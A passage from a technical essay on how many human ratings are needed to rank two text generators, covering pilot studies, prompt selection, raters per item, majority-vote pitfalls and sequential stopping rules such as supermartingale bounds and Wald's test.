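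A pilot of this size is too small to support that calculation. With 28 wins in 50, the 95 percent interval for the win rate runs from about 0.42 to 0.70, so the margin could be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.20. A negative margin would mean that people prefer the other system. The study would need 66 ratings if the margin is 0.20 and about 6,570 if it is 0.02, and no number would be enough if it is zero.

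If people had no preference between the two systems, A would still get 28 or more wins in almost a quarter of such pilots. The average margin in a 50-rating pilot of two equally preferred systems is 0.056 in one direction or the other, close to the 0.06 in the example. If the true margin were 0.02, the planned study with 731 ratings would detect it only about one time in five. The problem gets worse when a developer runs many pilots and follows up the most promising ones, because the largest observed margins are the most likely to be partly due to luck.

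A larger pilot helps, but it soon needs as many ratings as a study. To measure the margin to within 0.05, the evaluator needs about 385 ratings, more than a third of the number needed to detect a margin of 0.05.

Lee offers some evidence that early votes are informative. Among Chatbot Arena pairs, the margin after the first 50 votes had a correlation of 0.93 with the final margin. But these margins ranged from near zero to above 0.3, so the correlation could be high even if early votes only distinguished large margins from small ones. A small pilot can generally separate a margin of 0.30 from 0.05, but not 0.06 from 0.02. If 40 of 50 raters choose A, the margin is almost certainly above 0.15, and a short study will be enough to confirm which generator raters prefer. If 28 do, the pilot shows only that the comparison is probably not easy.

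Pilots are useful for other reasons. They reveal how often raters declare ties, how long a rating takes and whether people understand the question. An evaluator can then work out what the planned number of ratings will cost and choose among three courses:

- If the number is affordable, the study goes ahead at that size.
- If it isn't, the evaluator can look for prompts on which the two systems differ more, and accept a narrower claim.
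- Otherwise the evaluator declares the comparison unaffordable at the chosen margin. Lee's word for such a study is "underpowered", which tells readers that the limit lay in the budget.

If the pilot's result determines the size of the main study, the evaluator should exclude the pilot's ratings from the final count. Otherwise the total would depend on some of the ratings it includes, and the bound holds only if the total is fixed in advance. If the evaluator fixed the total beforehand and would use the pilot only to abandon a hopeless comparison, the first 50 ratings can count, because abandoning a comparison never certifies either generator as better.

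### Changing the prompts to widen the margin

Choosing prompts on which two systems differ can greatly reduce the number of ratings needed. Suppose people prefer A 70 percent of the time on a fifth of all prompts, such as long mathematical questions, and have no preference on the rest. The margin over all prompts is 0.04, which takes about 1,640 ratings to detect. The margin on the mathematical questions alone is 0.20, which takes only 66.

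The 66 ratings support a claim about mathematical questions only. If people prefer B by a margin of 0.06 on the other prompts, then B is ahead by 0.008 overall. A study restricted to mathematics would still certify A nine times out of ten, and that result would be correct for mathematics but not overall.

Arena's leaderboards contain a reversal of this kind. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest of the rankings, lists Gemini 4 Carbon 25 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on the general text board for late November. Claude leads by 53 points on the web development board, although it ran at a slightly different setting there. These leads convert to margins of 0.036 for Gemini in general use and 0.076 for Claude in web development. An evaluator who switched to web development prompts would need about 460 ratings instead of 2,000, and would probably certify Claude instead of Gemini.

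The choice of prompts can also widen the gaps between systems without changing their order much. In mid-November, the second and tenth models were 25 points apart on Arena's general board and 40 points apart when Arena counted only conversations with several turns. The first model was even further ahead on those conversations, but its score there was based on only 605 votes and had an uncertainty of 25 points.

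Lee argues that curated benchmarks generally widen margins because their prompts produce more consistent preferences, but the evidence is mixed. Among the well-sampled pairs, MT-Bench had a slightly smaller median margin than Chatbot Arena and a slightly larger share of near-ties. When Lee drew samples of equal size from both collections, preferences were easier to detect in MT-Bench. However, that comparison appears to include many Chatbot Arena pairs with fewer than 200 votes, so the two results cover different sets of pairs.

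Lee's main support is a comparison of model pairs that appear in both collections. The variance between prompts was about 1.5 times as high in Chatbot Arena (0.102) as in MT-Bench (0.066). But almost every Chatbot Arena prompt had only one vote for a given pair, so the effect of the prompt can't be separated from that of the rater, and all of the variation counts as variation between prompts. MT-Bench had several votes per prompt, so Lee could separate out another 0.015 as disagreement within prompts. Adding this back lowers the ratio to about 1.3. Also, with one vote per prompt, the variance equals 1/4 − m², so a high value only means that the margin m is small and doesn't explain why.

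An evaluator can leave out prompts on which two systems give identical answers without losing any information, because the margin on those prompts is known to be zero. If half the prompts are like this, leaving them out doubles the margin and cuts the number of ratings needed to a quarter. The evaluator can then halve the result to recover the margin over all prompts. The organisers of the 2025 WMT comparison also left out half of their test set, but the translations in that half were similar, not identical, so their margins were unknown.

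## One rater per item or several: a simulation and a crowdsourcing study

An evaluator with a budget of 1,000 ratings can have one rater judge each of 1,000 items or five raters judge each of 200. Researchers have usually wanted several opinions per item. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) surveyed rating-scale evaluations from a large 2019 conference on language processing. Of the experiments surveyed, 57 percent collected three ratings per item, and 69 percent tested 100 items or fewer.

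Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues tested whether it is worth having several raters per item instead of one, first in a simulation and then with paid raters. They used Hoeffding's rule to decide when each comparison could stop, and counted the ratings collected by then. Using one rater per item required the fewest ratings in both experiments.

### A model of ability and difficulty

In the simulation, each rater has an ability c between 0 and 1, and each item has a difficulty d between −1 and 1. The probability that the rater picks A's output is

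P(A) = (cd + 1)/2

A perfectly able rater (c = 1) always picks A when d is 1 and always picks B when d is −1. If c or d is zero, the rater is equally likely to pick A or B. The name "difficulty" is slightly misleading, because the hard items are those with d near zero. A rater with an ability of 0.9 who judges an item with a difficulty of 0.25 picks A with probability 0.6125.

The team drew the abilities of 100 raters evenly from the range 0.8 to 1. It drew the items' difficulties from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a mean of 0.25, 0.125 or 0.0625. These means give A a win rate of about 0.61, 0.56 and 0.53, respectively. A is the better system in all three settings, but not on every item. In the hardest setting, the difficulty d is negative for about 27 percent of items, so raters tend to prefer B's output on those items.

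Raters in this model differ only in how reliably they notice the better output. When d is positive, every rater with any ability is more likely to pick A than B. The model does not include raters who always prefer the longer output or who dislike A's style.

The team compared four ways of assigning raters, each of which produces one final answer per item:

- **One rater per item:** a randomly drawn rater judges each item.
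- **Fixed rater:** one randomly drawn person judges all the items.
- **Majority vote:** five or seven raters judge each item, and the majority decides.
- **Third rater on disagreement:** two raters judge each item, and a third decides if they disagree.

The team applied Hoeffding's rule after each final answer and stopped as soon as a ranking met the rule. The n in the half-width is the number of items, regardless of how many people judged each one. The team set the error level at 0.001, but checking a fixed-sample bound after every answer raises the true probability of error.

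### Ratings needed in the simulation

The table gives the average number of ratings needed to certify a ranking, over 1,000 runs.

| Strategy | Mean difficulty 0.25 | Mean difficulty 0.125 | Mean difficulty 0.0625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater per item | 338 | 1,440 | 4,491 |
| Fixed rater | 344 | 1,454 | 4,526 |
| Third rater on disagreement | 461 | 2,011 | 6,729 |
| Majority of five | 722 | 3,141 | 10,850 |
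| Majority of seven | 866 | 3,647 | 13,302 |

The break-even formula from the planning stage, ln(1/δ)/(2m²), comes fairly close to the first row. The average ability is 0.9, so the margins are 0.1125, 0.056 and 0.028, and the formula gives roughly 273, 1,092 and 4,367 ratings. The simulated averages are higher by 24, 32 and 3 percent.

Taking the majority vote of seven raters per item required between 2.5 and 3 times as many ratings in total as using one rater per item. A majority of seven picks the better output more reliably than one person, so it needed fewer items, about 124 instead of 338 in the easiest setting, but not few enough to offset the six extra ratings on each.

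The fixed rater did almost as well as a new random rater for each item, and the difference was not statistically significant. This was nearly inevitable under the model, because any single rater's ability is within about 11 percent of the average, so the choice of rater hardly changes the margin. By the break-even formula, using one random rater should add only about 1 percent to the average number of ratings. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues still preferred different raters, because many people can work at once and a single biased rater affects the result less.

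Evidence from real raters is mixed on how widely to share the work. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems. They simulated repeated studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They counted a methodology as stable if a second study usually put systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. Stability was highest for English–German when all raters did equal shares of the work, but for English–Chinese when a few raters did most of it.

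Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares. They attribute the Chinese result to raters who agreed on the overall ranking but not on individual documents, and they warn that a more stable ranking could be further from the true one. If a few translators share a preference, for instance, studies that rely on them will agree with one another but misrepresent what other readers prefer.

### The test on Mechanical Turk

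For the second experiment, Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The generators were three versions of Control-Generate-Augment (CGA), a 2020 program that writes short sentences with a chosen tense, sentiment and grammatical person. The team trained the full version and one weaker version on about 600,000 sentences from Yelp reviews, and the weakest version on about 1,300. In automatic checks, the weakest version used the requested tense 39 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the other weaker version and 98 percent for full CGA.

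This gave the team an easy comparison, between full CGA and the weakest version, and a hard one, between full CGA and the version trained on as much data. Raters chose the more natural sentence, meaning the one a native speaker was more likely to have produced. The team matched the sentences in each pair by length and requested attributes, and shuffled their order.

Each experiment had 500 pairs with ten ratings per pair, or 5,000 ratings at two cents each. The team ran the hard comparison twice, on different days. Raters had to be in the United States or Britain and have at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98 percent.

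To compare the strategies, the team drew random raters from the ten available for each pair, applied the stopping rule, and repeated this 100 times. They left out the fixed rater because Mechanical Turk couldn't guarantee that the same person would judge every pair. The table gives the average number of ratings needed. Its last column gives the share of runs with one rater per item that reached a decision within the 500 pairs; all runs with the other strategies reached one.

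| Comparison | Error level | One rater | Third rater on disagreement | Majority of five | Majority of seven | One-rater runs that decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.01 | 11 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100% |
| Easy | 0.001 | 19 | 43 | 70 | 98 | 100% |
| Easy | 0.0001 | 26 | 59 | 95 | 133 | 100% |
| Hard, first run | 0.01 | 273 | 327 | 452 | 501 | 95% |
| Hard, first run | 0.001 | 356 | 519 | 671 | 823 | 80% |
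| Hard, first run | 0.0001 | 385 | 701 | 1,010 | 1,235 | 49% |
| Hard, second run | 0.01 | 187 | 240 | 357 | 509 | 100% |
| Hard, second run | 0.001 | 281 | 430 | 668 | 954 | 100% |
| Hard, second run | 0.0001 | 350 | 603 | 987 | 1,266 | 96% |

One rater per item has the lowest average in every row, but the averages understate the ratings it needs where many runs failed to decide. In the first run of the hard comparison, at an error level of 0.0001, only 49 percent of runs reached a decision. The other 51 percent needed more than 500 ratings, so the median was also above 500, compared with the reported average of 385. If that average covers only the runs that decided, the average over all runs must be at least 444. One rater per item probably still needed fewer ratings than a majority of five, which took 1,010, but the difference is smaller than the table suggests.

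In the easy comparison, the majority-vote averages are the lowest the bound allows. Hoeffding's rule requires at least 10, 14 or 19 unanimous answers at these three error levels. With five raters per item, that means 50, 70 or 95 ratings, and with seven it means 70, 98 or 133, which are exactly the averages in the table. The majority must therefore have chosen CGA on every pair until the rule allowed a decision. More able raters could not have lowered these totals, while one rater per item came close to its own minimum.

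The same comparison casts doubt on the figures for the third-rater strategy. If two raters agree on each of ten pairs, the strategy should need 20 ratings. The reported average was 30, with no variation between runs, which would require the first two raters to disagree on every pair. But agreement in this comparison was high, so the team seems to have counted three ratings for every pair, even when two were enough.

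Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69 in the easy comparison and 0.27 and 0.38 in the two runs of the hard one. With agreement that low in the hard comparison, two random raters disagree on roughly 30 to 35 percent of pairs, so the third-rater strategy should take about 2.3 ratings per pair. This lowers its figures at the 0.01 level from 327 to about 256 and from 240 to about 184, practically the same as for one rater per item. At the stricter levels, one rater per item usually still needs fewer ratings, though the difference is small in the first run at 0.0001 once we allow for the undecided runs.

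The repeat also shows how much the number of ratings needed depends on who takes part. At an error level of 0.001, using one rater per item required 356 ratings on average in the first run and 281 in the second. The 99 percent confidence intervals, 326 to 380 and 259 to 303, don't overlap. These intervals reflect only the noise from redrawing the same 5,000 ratings, so they understate how far a new study might differ.

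### Why extra votes rarely pay

A majority vote makes each item more informative by widening the margin. Suppose raters judge independently and each favours A with probability p = 1/2 + m, where m is small. At least two of three raters then pick A with probability 3p² − 2p³. The slope of this function at p = 1/2 is 1.5, so a majority of three has a margin of about 1.5m. The factor is 1.875 for five raters and about 2.19 for seven.

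The number of items needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. Widening the margin by a factor of 1.5 cuts the number of items to 1/2.25, or 44 percent, of the original, but each item takes three ratings, so the total number of ratings rises by a factor of 3/2.25, or 1.33. The last column of the table assumes that the evaluator stops collecting ratings for an item once one output has a majority, as the third-rater strategy does for three raters.

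| Raters per item | Margin widens by | Items needed | Total ratings | Total if voting stops once settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 44% | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.875 | 28% | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 7 | 2.19 | 21% | 1.46 | 1.21 |

Majority voting wastes ratings because it discards the size of the majority. Votes of 7 to 0 and 4 to 3 both count as a single win, although the first is much stronger evidence. Asking a third rater only when the first two disagree avoids some of the waste, and near a tie this strategy needs only 11 percent more ratings than using one rater per item.

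The simulation found larger increases than this calculation. A majority of five took 2.1 to 2.4 times as many ratings as one rater per item, compared with the calculated 1.42, and a majority of seven took 2.5 to 3.0 times as many. The calculation's small-margin approximation explains little of the difference. In the easiest setting, an exact calculation with a win rate of 0.6125 on every item gives a factor of about 1.64 for seven raters, while the simulation gave 2.56. Both methods show that majority votes need more ratings, but the calculation is the safer guide to how many more.

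An evaluator could keep the size of each majority by averaging the ratings instead of voting. A 4-to-3 split would then score 0.57 and a unanimous vote 1. Hoeffding's inequality would still require as many items as with one rating each, because the margin is unchanged and the bound depends on the number of items. Five ratings per item would therefore require five times as many ratings in total. The bound would no longer hold if the evaluator entered all the ratings as if they were independent, because ratings of the same item tend to agree.

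A method that uses the variance gets some benefit from averaging, but one rating per item is still best for a fixed number of ratings. Let B be the total number of ratings and K the number per item. If σ² is the variance of the win rate from item to item and τ² is the average variance among ratings of the same item, the observed win rate has variance

(Kσ² + τ²)/B

Raising K only increases this. A second rating of the same item averages out only the differences between people, while a rating of a new item also averages out the differences between items.

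Riley and colleagues found the same pattern in their translation data. With the number of ratings held constant, studies that rated each document once were consistently more stable than studies that rated half as many documents twice. Their data had only three ratings per document, all from trained professionals, so they caution that the advice to rate each document once may not apply to less expert raters. Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues also cite a 2021 leaderboard study by Khashabi and colleagues in which one label per item gave less variable scores than several.

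Card and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite, since they advise researchers to use more raters per item. They simulated studies with graded scores and concluded that the common design of 100 items and three raters per item usually misses real differences unless they are large, at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they mainly compared three raters with ten on the same number of items, so the second design had more than three times as many ratings. Their advice is good for someone who can't add items, but the comparison doesn't show that 1,000 ratings are better spread over 100 items than over 1,000.

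### How a majority vote can reverse a ranking

Voting can also change which system wins. Suppose people prefer A by 55 to 45 on 60 percent of items, and prefer B by 90 to 10 on the other 40 percent. If the whole population voted on each item, A would win 60 percent of the items. But A's win rate is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.37, so people choose B 63 percent of the time. The results differ because the vote gives a narrow preference the same weight as an overwhelming one.

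A small panel would not produce this reversal. Seven raters often get a 55-to-45 item wrong by chance, and A would win only about 37 percent of the items. It would take more than 90 raters per item for A to win most of them. When preferences are clearer, a few raters are enough to produce the reversal. If people prefer A by 70 to 30 on 60 percent of items, and B by 85 to 15 on the rest, A's win rate is 0.48, but a majority of five would pick A on 51 percent of items and a majority of seven on 53 percent.

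With enough items, the rule would certify A in this second example, and lowering the error level would not prevent this. The error level limits the risk of a false claim about how many items A wins by majority vote, not about its win rate. An evaluator who uses majority votes should therefore report the result as a share of items. A reader who wants to know how often a user will prefer A needs the individual ratings.

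A majority vote makes more sense when the question has a correct answer. If raters say which of two translations gets a date wrong, a split of 55 to 45 means that many made a mistake, and a larger panel will usually get closer to the truth. Naturalness, the quality that raters judged on Mechanical Turk, is at least partly a matter of taste, so a minority vote is not necessarily an error.

### When several raters per item are worth having

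Extra raters can be good value when items are scarce or expensive. Generating another short sentence costs practically nothing, but an item might instead need a specialist to write the prompt, or a program to work for hours on its output. If an item costs a times as much to prepare as one rating, minimising the variance for a given amount of money leads to

K = √(a × τ²/σ²)

For forced choices, Fleiss's kappa is approximately the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items, so τ²/σ² is about (1 − kappa)/kappa. With the kappa of 0.27 from the first run of the hard comparison, the best number of raters per item is between one and two if an item costs as much as a rating, and about five if it costs ten times as much. With the kappa of 0.69 from the easy comparison, the best number is only about two even if an item costs ten times as much as a rating. To benefit from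 several raters per item, the evaluator has to average the ratings and use a bound that takes the variance into account, such as a betting interval.

Many raters are also necessary when a study measures the spread of opinion. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, point out that two comments can both receive the majority label "toxic" even though people were nearly evenly divided on one and almost unanimous on the other. They recommend using more items to match the majority, and more raters, often over ten per item, to capture the range of opinion.

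Their advice draws on simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), which compared two models built to reproduce human labels, one of them slightly worse by design. In an example with 2,500 ratings in total, the better model had the higher accuracy in 86 percent of runs with one rating on each of 2,500 items, 65 percent with ten ratings on each of 250 items, and 41 percent with 100 ratings on each of 25 items. More ratings per item helped both models match the majority label, which made the difference between them harder to see. When the researchers instead measured how closely each model reproduced the full distribution of labels, the smallest adequate studies had 40 or more ratings per item on every real dataset.

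Whether extra items or extra ratings per item help more depends on the measure and on the assumptions about raters. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that extra items helped most when the measure was the number of items on which one model came closer to the human average. Small errors in that average seldom change which model is closer, so making it more precise adds little. Extra ratings per item helped more when the measure was the average distance from the human average, because any change in the human average changes that distance. Even with 1,000 items, reaching significance on this measure took at least 25 raters per item.

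These simulations did not account for the same person usually rating many items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, did so by resampling real ratings in batches that shared the same raters. For accuracy on a set of social media comments, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500, but one rating per comment was still best. On a set of chatbot conversations, 40 ratings per conversation were best for accuracy. In all these studies, the human ratings also serve as the standard for scoring the models, so extra raters make that standard more precise. A forced choice between two outputs has no such standard, which makes the case for many raters weaker.

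An evaluator might also concentrate ratings on the types of prompt where two systems differ most. Lee analysed a two-stage scheme that first collects a small number of ratings for every type, then spends the rest on the most informative types. It helps only if the differences are concentrated in a few types. When they are spread evenly, no allocation does substantially better than rating each type in proportion to how often it occurs. The first stage also requires many ratings. For 20 types, Lee's guideline implies at least 30 ratings each, or 600 before the main study begins. The scheme tests for a difference in either direction on any type of prompt, so finding one doesn't establish which system people prefer overall.

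An evaluator with only one rating per item can't measure how often raters agree, so a few second ratings are useful even when one rater per item is the right design. With 1,000 ratings, the evaluator could cover 900 items and give 100 of them, chosen at random in advance, a second rater. Those 100 pairs of ratings would give the agreement rate to within about 10 percentage points. If the evaluator leaves the second ratings out of the ranking count, the half-width of the Hoeffding bound is only 5 percent larger than with 1,000 items rated once each.

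## Stopping early without raising the error rate

An evaluator who checks the ratings as they arrive could save money by stopping as soon as one system is clearly ahead, and wouldn't have to guess the margin beforehand. The basic form of Hoeffding's inequality doesn't allow this, because its half-width is valid only at a single number of ratings chosen in advance. An analyst who recomputes it after every rating adds another chance of error each time.

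### How repeated looks add up

Suppose people have no preference between A and B, and the analyst tests only whether A is better, at an error level of 0.05. If the analyst checks once, after 500 ratings, they wrongly conclude that A is better in about 0.7 percent of studies. This is far below 5 percent because Hoeffding's bound is loose. If the analyst instead checks after every rating and stops at the first positive result, they make this error within 30 ratings in 4 percent of studies and within 500 in about 9 percent. Also testing whether B is better roughly doubles these rates.

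The extra errors come from early leads that would have faded with more ratings. If A is far ahead of B after 80 ratings but even with it after 500, an analyst who stops at 80 reports that A is better, while one who checks only at 500 reports no difference.

Checking for longer makes this worse without limit. According to the law of the iterated logarithm, the excess of heads over n/2 in n tosses of a fair coin climbs again and again to nearly

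√(n ln(ln n) / 2)

Hoeffding's rule ranks A above B when A's wins exceed n/2 by more than √(n ln(1/δ)/2). If the two systems are equal, the excess still comes close to √(n ln(ln n)/2) again and again, and ln(ln n) eventually exceeds any fixed ln(1/δ). An analyst who keeps collecting ratings until the rule is met is therefore certain to rank one of two equal systems above the other. At an error level of 0.05, ln(ln n) reaches ln(1/δ) only at about 485 million ratings, so in practice the 9 percent matters more than this certainty.

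Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues checked their rule after every answer, so their stated probability of 0.999 does not hold. Because the bound is loose, the repeated checks raise the error rate less than they would with a tighter bound. For two equally preferred systems, the rule would declare a ranking in roughly 0.35 percent of studies by 500 ratings and 0.8 percent by 15,000, the number of items in their hardest simulation, which makes the probability of avoiding a false ranking about 0.992. False rankings would have been rarer in the simulations, where one system was better.

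Methods with less slack do much worse when the ranking is checked repeatedly. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and checked the ranking at 200 evenly spaced points. They corrected for the number of pairs and set the error level at 5 percent. With McNemar's exact test, which applies the binomial test to the questions that only one of two models gets right, at least one false statement appeared in 30 percent of runs. With a normal approximation, the figure was 51 percent. With a single planned check, the figures were 3.3 and 3.6 percent, so the increase came entirely from checking repeatedly.

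Six tied models are a hard case, and the two error rates fell to 4.6 and 11.7 percent when the simulated models differed in accuracy by steps of 0.004. A method that Khosravi and Huo designed for continuous checking produced a false statement in 1.6 percent of runs with six tied models and 0.2 percent of runs with the 0.004 steps.

### Dividing the error level among planned looks

The simplest repair is to decide in advance how many times to look. The probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact called the union bound. If the analyst plans K looks and allows each an error probability of δ/K, the total is at most δ. The half-width at each look becomes

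t = √(ln(K/δ) / (2n))

The number of ratings needed to certify a given margin grows by a factor of ln(K/δ)/ln(1/δ). For ten looks, this factor is 1.77 at an error level of 0.05 and 1.33 at 0.001. With a margin of 0.06 and an error level of 0.05, the break-even number rises from 417 to 736. If one of the ten looks comes at 500 ratings, Hoeffding's bound requires 287 wins instead of 278, so our 280 wins leave the comparison undecided. The exact binomial test at δ/10 requires 280 wins, so it certifies A.

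The shares of the error rate can be unequal. An analyst who expects to need the full budget could allow 0.001 at each of nine early looks and keep 0.041 for the last one. The last look then requires 7 percent more ratings than a study with a single look, and the analyst can still stop early if the preference is very large.

The union bound is stricter than necessary because successive looks share most of their ratings, so their errors tend to occur together. Group-sequential designs, which are used in medical trials, account for this overlap. With ten looks and an overall error level of 0.05, Stuart Pocock's 1977 design allows about 0.0106 at each look, compared with 0.005 under the union bound. These designs usually rely on a normal approximation and on looks scheduled in advance.

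To check after every rating, up to a maximum of T, an analyst can set K equal to T. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves that the bound then holds at any stopping point up to T, however the analyst chooses it. With a maximum of 2,000 ratings and an error level of 0.05, certifying a margin of 0.06 takes about 1,470 ratings.

To avoid setting a maximum number of ratings, the analyst can allow an error probability of δ/(n(n + 1)) at the nth rating. Since 1/(n(n + 1)) equals 1/n − 1/(n + 1), successive terms cancel, and these probabilities add up to δ even if the study never ends. The half-width is √(ln(n(n + 1)/δ)/(2n)). This bound is time-uniform, meaning that it holds simultaneously for every number of ratings. However, a margin of 0.06 takes about 2,600 ratings, more than six times as many as checking the results only once.

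### A process that can be checked after every rating

A better time-uniform bound comes from the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. Let S be the number of wins for A in the first n ratings, choose a positive number λ before the study, and after each rating compute

M = exp(λ(S − n/2) − nλ²/8)

M starts at 1. Each win multiplies it by exp(λ/2 − λ²/8) and each loss by exp(−λ/2 − λ²/8). If people have no preference or prefer B, the expected value of this factor is at most 1 by Hoeffding's lemma. So whatever the earlier ratings were, the expected value of M after the next rating is no higher than its current value. This makes M a nonnegative supermartingale.

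Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a process of this kind, starting at 1, has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ (Ville's inequality). The analyst can therefore check M after every rating and certify A the first time M reaches 1/δ, which is 20 at an error level of 0.05.

*Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) gives a short proof. Suppose the gambler leaves when their wealth reaches 1/δ or after N rounds, whichever comes first. No rule for leaving can turn a fair game into a favourable one, so the gambler's expected wealth on leaving is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability of leaving with at least 1/δ is at most δ. This holds for every N, so it also holds for a game with no limit on the number of rounds.

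Now take a margin of 0.06. The best choice of λ turns out to be four times the margin, or 0.24. M reaches 20 when

S − n/2 ≥ ln(20)/0.24 + 0.03n = 12.48 + 0.03n

The required excess of wins starts at 12.48 and rises by 0.03 per rating. If A's win rate is 0.56, its expected excess rises by 0.06 per rating and reaches the required excess when 0.06n = 12.48 + 0.03n, or n ≈ 416. The fixed-sample formula, ln(1/δ)/(2m²), gives the same break-even number.

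The analyst can check the results as often as they like, but the line lies above the fixed-sample boundary everywhere except at 416 ratings, where the two touch. After 100 ratings, the line requires 66 wins and the fixed-sample rule 63. After 2,000, the line requires 1,073 and the fixed-sample rule 1,055. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales*, trace this result to a 1997 theorem by David Blackwell, which gives the same error probability as Hoeffding's inequality for a much larger set of possible errors.

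Hoeffding's bound overstates the chance of error for a single look at the data, which leaves room for extra looks. The bound relies on Markov's inequality, which is loose for samples that end far past the threshold. A study that stops on reaching the threshold never gets far past it, so its true error rate is close to the limit. With λ = 0.24 and two equal systems, the true probability of ever certifying A is about 4.7 percent, compared with the permitted 5 percent.

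### How long such a study lasts

With a win rate of 0.56 and λ = 0.24, the study takes about 420 ratings on average. Half of all studies finish within about 320 ratings, but one in ten takes more than about 840. An exact binomial test with a fixed number of ratings has 90 percent power at about 600. The sequential study is shorter on average, but an evaluator who has promised a result by a certain date may prefer the fixed one.

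The average length of the study depends on how well λ suits the true margin. At a true margin m, the logarithm of M grows on average by λm − λ²/8 per rating. If λ is optimal for half the true margin, growth is three quarters of the maximum and the study takes a third longer, about 555 ratings in our example. If λ is optimal for double the true margin, the average growth is zero, so M reaches 20 only through chance fluctuations and the expected length of the study is infinite. With any larger λ, M tends to shrink and the study may never finish.

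It is therefore safer to guess the margin too low. An evaluator who cares about margins of 0.02 or more can set λ to 0.08, and the study will eventually certify A at any larger margin. However, it will use more ratings than necessary when A is much better. It needs about 750 ratings at a margin of 0.06 and 250 at 0.16, where 59 could have been enough with a larger λ.

To avoid relying on one guess for λ, the analyst can compute M for several values and average the results. The average also starts at 1 and does not tend to grow when people have no preference, so Ville's inequality still applies. The analyst must choose the values and their weights before seeing the ratings, because picking the λ with the largest M afterward would break the guarantee.

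With four values of λ, the average reaches 20 by the time the best one reaches 80. In practice it reaches 20 sooner, because neighbouring values also contribute. Averaging over λ = 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64, which suit margins from 0.02 to 0.16, takes about 560 ratings to reach 20 at a margin of 0.06.

To test both directions, the analyst runs a second process that counts wins for B and requires one of the two processes to reach 2/δ, which is 40 at an error level of 0.05. This raises the break-even number by 23 percent.

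### Wald's test, and when to give up

Abraham Wald published the best-known sequential test in 1945. His sequential probability ratio test compares two specific hypotheses, such as a win rate of 0.56 and a win rate of 0.50. After every rating, the analyst computes how many times more probable the ratings are under the first hypothesis than under the second. Each win multiplies this ratio by 0.56/0.50, or 1.12, and each loss by 0.44/0.50, or 0.88. The ratio therefore changes in the same way as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and stakes 12 percent of current wealth on every rating. By Ville's inequality, if the true win rate is 0.50, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 0.05, so the analyst can stop and reject 0.50 at the 0.05 level as soon as it does.

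Wald's test also has a lower limit, such as 0.1, and the analyst abandons the comparison if the ratio falls that far. Abandoning a comparison can't produce a false ranking, so the error level is unaffected. If the true win rate is 0.56, the probability of abandoning the comparison is at most 10 percent, again by Ville's inequality, applied this time to the reciprocal of the ratio.

With limits of 20 and 0.1, Wald's test needs about 350 ratings on average if the win rate is 0.56 and about 290 if people have no preference. The fixed-sample exact test needs about 600 in both cases for the same limits on the two error rates. Wald's test is slowest when the win rate is between the two hypotheses, and takes about 500 ratings on average at 0.53.

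### Published time-uniform bounds

With a straight boundary, the interval's half-width after n ratings is 12.48/n + 0.03. This never falls below 0.03, so the analyst can't measure the win rate more precisely than that, however many ratings come in. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, derive curved boundaries whose half-width shrinks to zero. These boundaries give a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each number of ratings, that simultaneously contain the true value with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

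One construction, which they call stitching, divides the study into periods, each twice as long as the last. Every period gets its own straight line, with λ chosen to suit the middle of the period, and its own share of the error level. The shares shrink fast enough to add up to no more than δ. For ratings between 0 and 1, the two-sided half-width is

0.85 √((ln(ln(2n)) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ)) / n)

The published formula has 1.7 instead of 0.85 because it applies to observations with twice the spread. The term ln(ln(2n)) matches the law of the iterated logarithm, so no time-uniform bound can shrink at a faster rate in the long run. At 500 ratings and an error level of 0.05, the half-width is 0.091, compared with 0.061 for a bound checked only once. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) uses an earlier bound by Shengjia Zhao and colleagues, which gives 0.109.

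Howard and colleagues recommend the stitched formula only when a simple expression is essential. For most purposes they prefer a mixture, which averages M over a continuous range of λ instead of a few values. The analyst tunes the mixture to the number of ratings that seems most likely. At that number, with both directions tested at 0.05, the half-width is 3.0 standard deviations of the sample mean, compared with 2.7 for a single look with Hoeffding's bound. The half-width rises to 3.6 standard deviations at a hundred times as many ratings, so a rough guess of the number is enough.

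The table compares the boundaries for a one-sided test at an error level of 0.05. The figures are break-even numbers, which show when the expected path reaches each boundary.

| Boundary | Margin 0.02 | Margin 0.06 | Margin 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single look, planned for this margin | 3,745 | 416 | 59 |
| One of ten planned looks | 6,623 | 736 | 104 |
| Every rating, share δ/(n(n + 1)) | about 29,500 | about 2,600 | about 280 |
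| M with λ = 0.24 | may never cross | 416 | 96 |
| M with λ = 0.08 | 3,745 | 749 | 250 |
| M averaged over four values of λ | about 5,460 | about 560 | about 78 |
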